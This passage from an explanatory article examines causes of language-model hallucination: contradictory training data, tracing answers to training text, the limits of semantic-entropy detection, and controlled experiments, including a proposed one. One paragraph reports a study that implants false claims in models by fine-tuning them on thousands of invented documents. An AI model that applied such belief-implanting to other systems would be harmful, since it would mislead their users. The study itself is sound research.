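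The study also doesn't show that the models' answers came from these datasets, as Gracia acknowledges. The five models' training data isn't fully public, and the study included no control questions about laws that had never needed correcting. Gracia had predicted that training a model on the legal dataset would clearly increase how often it preferred the erroneous passage. In a separate test, the trained model preferred that passage in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the model it was built from.

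### Exact matching over trillions of tokens

A few developers publish all their training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, releases this data with its OLMo models, including the post-training examples. In 2025 it added OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages of a model's answer that occur word for word in the data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

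The tool in *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match starting at a given token of the answer, the software looks up where the answer from that token onward would belong in this list. One of the two neighbouring entries gives the longest match. Each step of the lookup halves the part of the list left to search, so searching a trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

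The software repeats this for every token of the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search takes about four and a half seconds.

OLMoTrace is better at tracing a distinctive sentence that a model has copied than at finding the source of a wrong date. If the model writes "The lighthouse opened in 1847" and the source document reads "First lit in 1847, the tower...", the two share only "in 1847", which also appears in many unrelated pages. The filter will probably drop a match this short and common.

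A highlighted sentence can also be false even if every document it matches is true. The tool merges overlapping matches, so one highlight may combine text from several documents. Suppose a model blends two birth dates into "The singer was born on 3 May 1953". One document could contain the words up to "May", and another, about a different event, could contain "May 1953". The whole sentence might then appear to come from the training text, although no document contains it.

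The main limitation of OLMoTrace for finding contradictions is that it searches only for what the model wrote. If the model wrote 1847, OLMoTrace may find documents that give 1847, but finding documents that give 1874 requires a separate search.

Many of the matches have little to do with the question. In an automatic evaluation, 63% of the documents the tool listed first were relevant. In The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*, a question about Microsoft's 50th anniversary brought up a document about the Soviet Union. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

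When a model's answer exactly matches its training data, the model may have memorised the answer or calculated it. According to GeekWire, Ai2 found the sum 36 + 59 and its answer, 95, several times in its training data, which suggests that a model could have memorised it. Anthropic had studied the same sum in its own model and traced the answer to calculations inside the network. These findings are compatible because they concern different models, and because a model may still calculate an answer it has seen many times.

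### Documents that state an answer and documents that influence it

The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect a model's answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) showed this with an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers had trained the model themselves on C4, a public web corpus of 160 billion tokens, so they knew exactly what its training data contained.

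"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares two ways of finding the source of an answer. BM25, a standard search method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and answer. TrackStar, the method the paper introduces, estimates how training on a passage would change the model's parameters and ranks the passage highly if that change would make the answer more probable.

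BM25's top ten results included at least one passage stating the fact for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each passage, TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's. Some of TrackStar's passages only made a type of answer more likely. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was about an orchestra from Amsterdam.

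Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers they had marked as wrong. For 28.5% of these, at least one of the top ten passages supported the answer. Many of those answers were in fact right but differed from the answer key, which listed Ricky Gervais, for instance, as a comedian when the model had called him an actor. Far more passages matched only part of the question or answer, such as a surname, which suggests the model was often guessing from fragments.

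The corpus could support more than 28.5% of the answers, since TrackStar misses many passages that state an answer. Still, this is some of the best evidence from a model whose training text is fully known, and it gives little reason to think that most wrong answers repeat a false document. Like the senator test, it doesn't show how often the corpus contained both the right answer and the wrong one.

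### Substitute corpora and missing comparisons

Most of the package results in HALoGEN use substitutes for unpublished training data, with C4 standing in for the Llama models' data and OpenWebText for the GPT models' data. A package name missing from C4 may still have been in Llama's training text, and a name found in OpenWebText may not have been used to train GPT-4.

The choice of corpus can matter a lot, even within one family of models. *Gaperon* (2025) estimates that 24% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, appear word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Someone who used the older corpus to study the newer model would miss nearly all of these matches.

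Researchers still sometimes search a substitute corpus instead of a model's actual training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces the confidence that models express back to training text. For several OLMo 2 models it uses an index of Dolma v1.7, but Liu and colleagues list a different collection as OLMo 2's pretraining data. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a public corpus in place of Llama 2's unpublished data, is more explicit about the problem. It describes the passages that the model reproduces as text from that corpus, not as confirmed training examples.

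Even with the right corpus and a document that clearly states the false answer, a match is only a correlation. So is the association that Sun and colleagues measured between Olmo's hallucinations and Dolma. People and models can make the same mistake independently. A programmer who guesses a package name from the usual conventions may write the same wrong name as a model that has learned those conventions, even if the model never saw the programmer's post.

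The natural test is to remove the matching documents and retrain the model. Ai2 came close to doing this, as Liu (2025) describes in *Going beyond open data*. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in post-training examples, and Ai2 removed statements about cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. Liu doesn't report whether the larger model avoided the mistake. Even if it did, the two models differ in size, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of removing those statements.

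## Experiments that tell the causes apart

Researchers can test a cause by changing the training text or the sampling and checking whether the answers change as they should if that cause is responsible. This tests the cause more directly than searching the training text does.

### What each cause predicts

Suppose someone repeatedly asks a model when a lighthouse opened. The table shows what each cause would do on its own. The temperature is 1 in every row except the last.

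| Cause | Answers over many samples | Are the wrong answers attested? | Greedy decoding | Deleting a false version and retraining | Adding true copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory text with one rival answer | Two, in steady proportions | Yes | Always gives the more common version | Removes the errors | Makes errors rarer |
| Random errors alongside the truth | The true one and many rare ones | Yes | Usually right | Helps a little | Makes errors rarer |
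| Undisputed false statement | One | Yes | Still wrong | Leaves the model ignorant | Creates a conflict |
| Missing fact | Many | No | Repeats one invented answer | Nothing to delete | Removes the errors once the model learns the fact |
| Dominant association | One or a few | Only for another subject | Wrong if the association is stronger | Nothing false to delete | Makes errors rarer |
| High temperature | Mostly the top answer, with scattered others | Usually not | Right if the top answer is right | Little effect | Little effect if the model already knows the fact |

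Training that rewards guessing has no row because it mainly affects how often a model answers instead of declining.

Now suppose that the lighthouse opened in 1874 and the model gives that year in 40 of 100 answers. If the other 60 all give 1847, the likely cause is contradictory training data, with perhaps four pages giving 1874 and six giving 1847. Greedy decoding would then give 1847 every time. A model retrained without the six false pages should always give 1874. Adding ten true pages instead would make 14 of the 20 pages right, so about 70% of sampled answers should be right, and greedy decoding should switch to 1874.

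If the other 60 answers are scattered over dozens of years, the cause could be random errors in the training data or a high temperature. Greedy decoding would give 1874 in both cases, but the training pages about the lighthouse should contain those wrong years only if random errors are the cause.

If all 100 answers give the same wrong answer, 1847, the most likely cause is a false statement that nothing else in the training data contradicts. Deleting it would leave the model to guess. Adding ten true pages to ten false ones would raise accuracy from zero to 50%, but it would also raise the entropy of the answers from 0 to 1 bit, so someone who measured only consistency would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

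Testing the effect of deleting one version of a fact requires training a fresh model without it, as Pham and colleagues did with their twin models, because further training on the right answer may not remove the old one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, then continued training on the same sentences with new answers. The models almost completely stopped giving the old answers. But when asked whether an old answer was correct, they still answered yes, as they did for the new one.

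Yes-or-no questions might therefore reveal a conflict that sampling misses. A model that has stored both years should answer yes to 1874 and 1847 but no to 1861. The third year is a control for models that agree with almost anything a user suggests.

### Why high entropy can mean conflict or ignorance

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes the use of semantic entropy as a measure of intra-memory conflict, while most work on detecting hallucinations treats it as a sign that a model doesn't know the answer. Semantic entropy alone therefore can't show whether a model has learned conflicting answers or doesn't know the answer.

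A model could have an entropy of 0.97 bits because it has read six pages dating the lighthouse to 1874 and four dating it to 1847. The entropy would be the same if the model had read nothing about this lighthouse but had learned that one builder finished 60% of the lights on that coast in 1874 and the rest in 1847. High entropy on obscure questions could also have hidden any effect of conflict in DynamicQA. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* calls for new measures of intra-memory conflict.

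Answers can also vary because a question has several right answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* gives the example of how many members a criminal jury has. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction.

Counting the distinct answers can help. A conflict between two versions should produce two answers however often someone asks, while an ignorant model should keep producing new ones. The Good–Turing method, which also underlies the singleton rate, estimates the total number of answers that a model might give:

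estimated number of answers = K × N / (N − n₁),

where N is the number of samples, K is the number of different answers among them, and n₁ is the number of answers that appeared only once. Ten samples with six for 1874 and four for 1847 give an estimate of 2. If the model instead chose evenly among 50 years, ten samples would typically contain about nine different ones, eight of which appeared once. The estimate is then 9 × 10 / 2 = 45.

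This test doesn't work for every conflict. If the model gives 1847 a probability of 0.95 and 1874 only 0.05, all ten samples will be 1847 about 60% of the time. The test also can't identify the model that learned only about the builder, because that model also gives just two answers.

Searching the training data for the answers can separate these cases. If some pages about this lighthouse give one year and some give the other, the model probably learned a conflict. If no page gives either year, the model inferred or invented them. Repeated sampling makes the search easier too, because OLMoTrace looks only for text that the model wrote, and a model that switches between the two years will eventually write both.

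### How well semantic entropy detects errors

Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy separately on errors that varied across samples and errors that didn't. For each wrong greedy answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia).

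| Model | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Semantic entropy was good at detecting errors that varied between answers but useless for errors the model repeated. This failure comes partly from its definition, since it compares an answer only with the model's other answers, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out. Detection scores below 0.5 make sense because right answers sometimes vary, so the repeated errors tended to have lower entropy than the right answers.

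A detector's overall score therefore depends on what share of the errors are self-consistent. If half of Llama's errors on SciQ were self-consistent, the detector's AUROC would be roughly 0.67, halfway between 0.88 and 0.46.

Self-consistent errors may make up a larger share of hallucinations as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much less common with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. This would be expected if larger models fill gaps in their knowledge but also learn the falsehoods in their training text.

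Another result makes it less clear that the training text causes these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. If most of these errors were popular falsehoods from the web, the two models would presumably share more of them. But the low overlap may only mean that the larger model learned more of the right answers. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes, and call for controlled experiments.

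A self-consistent error can also come from a conflict in the training data. Suppose the model gives the wrong year, 1847, a probability of 0.9 and the right year, 1874, a probability of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.988 and 0.012, and all 15 samples will contain the wrong year about 83% of the time, compared with 21% at a temperature of 1. So the test can't distinguish a falsehood that the training data never contradicts from one that it contradicts but the model still favors.

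Semantic entropy did worse overall on a more recent model. *From Tokens to Semantics* tested it on seven sets of tasks, with 10 or 20 samples per question from GPT-5.4, and the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers had all their samples in one group, which makes the entropy zero.

Some of those samples may have disagreed. The software grouped answers by the similarity of their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two sentences that differ only in a year can have very similar embeddings. In one example, the model gave 15 December 2021 for an event on the same day in 2022. A method that puts those two dates in one group could also miss a conflict between 1847 and 1874.

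Token probabilities sometimes help detect errors when the samples all agree. With GPT-5.4, a score based on them reached an AUROC of 0.81 on handwritten cheques, where semantic entropy scored 0.50. But they miss falsehoods to which the model gives a high probability. A second model can improve detection. On Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, a detector trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.79, and adding the internal activity of another model as it read the same answer raised this to 0.87.

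### Does a higher temperature expose more errors?

A higher temperature makes right answers vary more as well as wrong ones, so it doesn't necessarily make hallucinations easier to detect.

*From Tokens to Semantics* tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 with a detector that combines semantic entropy and token probabilities. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.71 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, whose questions can have several valid answers, it fell from 0.70 to 0.46. Each set had only about 200 questions, and the scores are for the combined detector, so they don't show how semantic entropy alone changed. Still, they don't support simply raising the temperature.

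*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with a different kind of detector. The detector was trained on the attention patterns of Llama 3.1 8B as the model answered trivia questions, and it detected errors better when the answers were sampled at a higher temperature. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each temperature, so a larger number of errors can't explain the improvement.

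However, Binkowski and colleagues mention a change in the kind of errors as one possible explanation. Sampling at a high temperature adds errors on questions the model would have answered correctly at a low temperature, because it sometimes picks unlikely tokens. These errors may be easier to detect. If so, the detector may not have become any better at finding the errors that already occurred at low temperatures.

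### Published experiments that vary two causes

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closest to varying contradiction and exposure (the number of times a model sees a fact) independently. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 fictional people. Each document contained two paragraphs about each of three people. In the first paragraph about each person, they replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the facts with random alternatives, so some documents contradicted themselves.

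They also trained models on data that differed in how often each person appeared. In one version everyone appeared equally often, and in the other a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as on the web. They then gave the models biographies of people who weren't in the training data and measured how often the models could complete a fact from the biography.

| Facts altered | Accuracy, equal exposure | Accuracy, unequal exposure |
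|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

More contradiction in the training data made the models worse at using the supplied text, but much less so when some people appeared in the data more often than others. Kim and colleagues suggest that the rarely mentioned people helped preserve this ability, because a model that hasn't memorised a person's facts has to get them from the text. An experiment that varies only contradiction could therefore get very different results depending on how often each fact appears.

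The study can't show whether contradictions cause fabrication, because it measured whether models followed the prompt or their memory and didn't separate invented answers from those found in a source.

Li and colleagues varied both conflict and text quality. Besides using the conflicting biographies, they trained models on single styles with no conflict. The models learned newspaper and scientific text faster and more accurately than casual text, so text quality matters even without contradictions. But the researchers tested models by having them choose among supplied answers or by comparing the probabilities of two answers that appeared in the training data, so the results can't show what a model would invent. Dang and colleagues varied the share and number of unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning data without any conflict, and measured only accuracy.

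Krestnikov's mathematics experiments did count answers that appeared nowhere in the training data. When the errors were random, the model gave the correct solution almost the same share of the probability whether the training data contained both a correct and a wrong solution to each problem or only one of the two. This is evidence against contradiction as a cause of fabrication, although the corpus with one solution per problem was still inconsistent as a whole, because problems with wrong solutions were similar to others with correct ones.

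*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested how many documents it takes to implant a falsehood in a finished model. The models typically began to accept a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 invented documents supporting it, and the least plausible claims benefited most from further documents. With the total amount of training fixed, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 made little difference for plausible claims, but it cut one measure of acceptance from 80% to 50% for an implausible one. Implausible claims presumably conflict with more of what a model has already learned, so this is a rough test of how conflict weighs against the number of copies of a claim. It also suggests that correcting a real model could take far more than the ten true pages in the lighthouse example.

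### A proposed experiment

None of these studies varied conflict, undisputed errors, exposure and temperature together while counting invented answers. The following design is a proposal for doing so. Researchers would train small models from scratch on biographies of fictional people, each with a birthplace drawn from a list of 200 cities, and vary four things:

- **Conflict.** One rival birthplace appears in 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the documents about a person.
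- **Undisputed errors.** For 0%, 10% or 30% of people, every document gives the same false birthplace.
- **Exposure.** A person appears in 10, 50 or 250 documents. Another group doesn't appear at all.
- **Temperature.** The researchers sample answers at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

The experiment needs 12 corpora, because changing the temperature requires no new training and one corpus can contain people with different exposures. Five training runs per corpus make 60 runs in total. Kim and colleagues' runs took four to six hours each on one graphics processor, so a similar set-up would need a few hundred hours.

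The hardest part is holding exposure fixed. Replacing four of ten true documents with false ones adds a rival answer, but it also removes four true documents. The experiment therefore needs a comparison group with six true documents and four that mention the person without giving a birthplace. Both groups would then have the same number of documents in total and the same number of true ones. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses similar padding in an experiment on competing associations. It raises the frequency of one association from 5% of the sentences about a person to as much as 70%, and fills the remaining space with a neutral fact.

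Each answer would fall into one of four categories: correct, attested but wrong, unattested, or abstention. An answer would count as attested only if a document gives it as that person's birthplace, so a blind guess would match the rival birthplace only about once in 200 tries.

Pretraining does little to make a base model output "I don't know", so the researchers would test each model before and after a short round of fine-tuning. One version of the fine-tuning would use examples that always give an answer, and the other would include examples with "I don't know" as the answer to questions about unfamiliar people.

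| Hypothesis | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Conflict only makes models waver | Attested wrong answers rise in line with the rival's share, but unattested answers stay level with the comparison group |
| Conflict causes fabrication | Unattested answers rise with the rival's share and exceed those in the comparison group |
| Models repeat undisputed errors | Attested wrong answers rise with the share of people affected, even at temperature 0 |
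| Missing facts cause fabrication | Unattested answers become rarer as exposure rises, with or without conflict |
| High temperature causes fabrication | Unattested answers rise with temperature even for well-learned facts, and almost disappear at 0 |
| Rewarded guessing causes fabrication | Fine-tuning that never shows "I don't know" produces more unattested answers, mainly for rare or absent people |

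Suppose each person has 250 documents, 40% of which give the rival birthplace. At a temperature of 1, a model that only switches between the two documented birthplaces should give the correct one 60% of the time and the rival 40% of the time. If the tested model instead gives 55% correct answers, 35% rival answers and 10% that no document gives, while only 1% of answers in the comparison group are unattested, that would confirm the strong form of the contradiction hypothesis. A smaller effect could also be enough. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference between 1% and 3% would be more than three standard errors, although it would also need to recur across training runs.

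Another test would use people about whom the training documents agree. If the model gives more unattested answers about them when the rest of the corpus contains more conflict, it has probably learned that birthplaces are unpredictable in general. If unattested answers increase only for people with conflicting documents, the cause is more specific to those people.

(The undisputed errors are a slightly odd condition. For a fictional person, such an error is false only in the researchers' answer key, and the model has no way to tell it from a fact. It would be surprising if the model didn't repeat it. The condition is still useful for checking that falsehood without conflict leaves the number of unattested answers unchanged.)

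### Would the results apply to large models?

Some patterns from small synthetic experiments also appear in larger models. When the prompt conflicted with what they had memorized, Kim and colleagues' small models at first tended to follow the prompt, then relied more on memorized information as training went on. Kim and colleagues found the same shift during ordinary pretraining in saved versions of Pythia, a family of open models, at every size they tested, up to 6.9 billion parameters.

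The effect of exposure also seems to carry over to larger models. In small experiments, Davidson and colleagues found that models could recognise a new fact before they could produce it, and that both abilities improved with more training. They then tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models more often produced the right answer for recent and widely reported events. For less well-covered events, they could often recognise the answer without producing it, or do neither. Coverage is only a stand-in for the number of training documents, but the order, with recognition before production, matched the small experiments.

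Other results are less encouraging. Pham and colleagues' interventions had much weaker effects on real people and events than on fictional ones, and the probability that Krestnikov's models assigned to the correct solution varied widely with model size. Post-training can also reverse what a model learned from contradictions. After instruction tuning, Pythia followed its memory over a conflicting prompt in 18% of cases, down from 87%, and the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model fell from 55% to 21%.

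Synthetic biographies also leave out many of the cues that help or mislead a model trained on real text. A real person's name gives clues about their birthplace, and a model can confuse that person with someone famous who has a similar name. A small experiment is therefore better at showing whether contradiction can cause fabrication than at estimating what share of a commercial model's errors it explains. A developer of an open model could estimate that share more accurately by adding the same fictional people, with and without conflicting documents, to the real web text in a full pretraining run.
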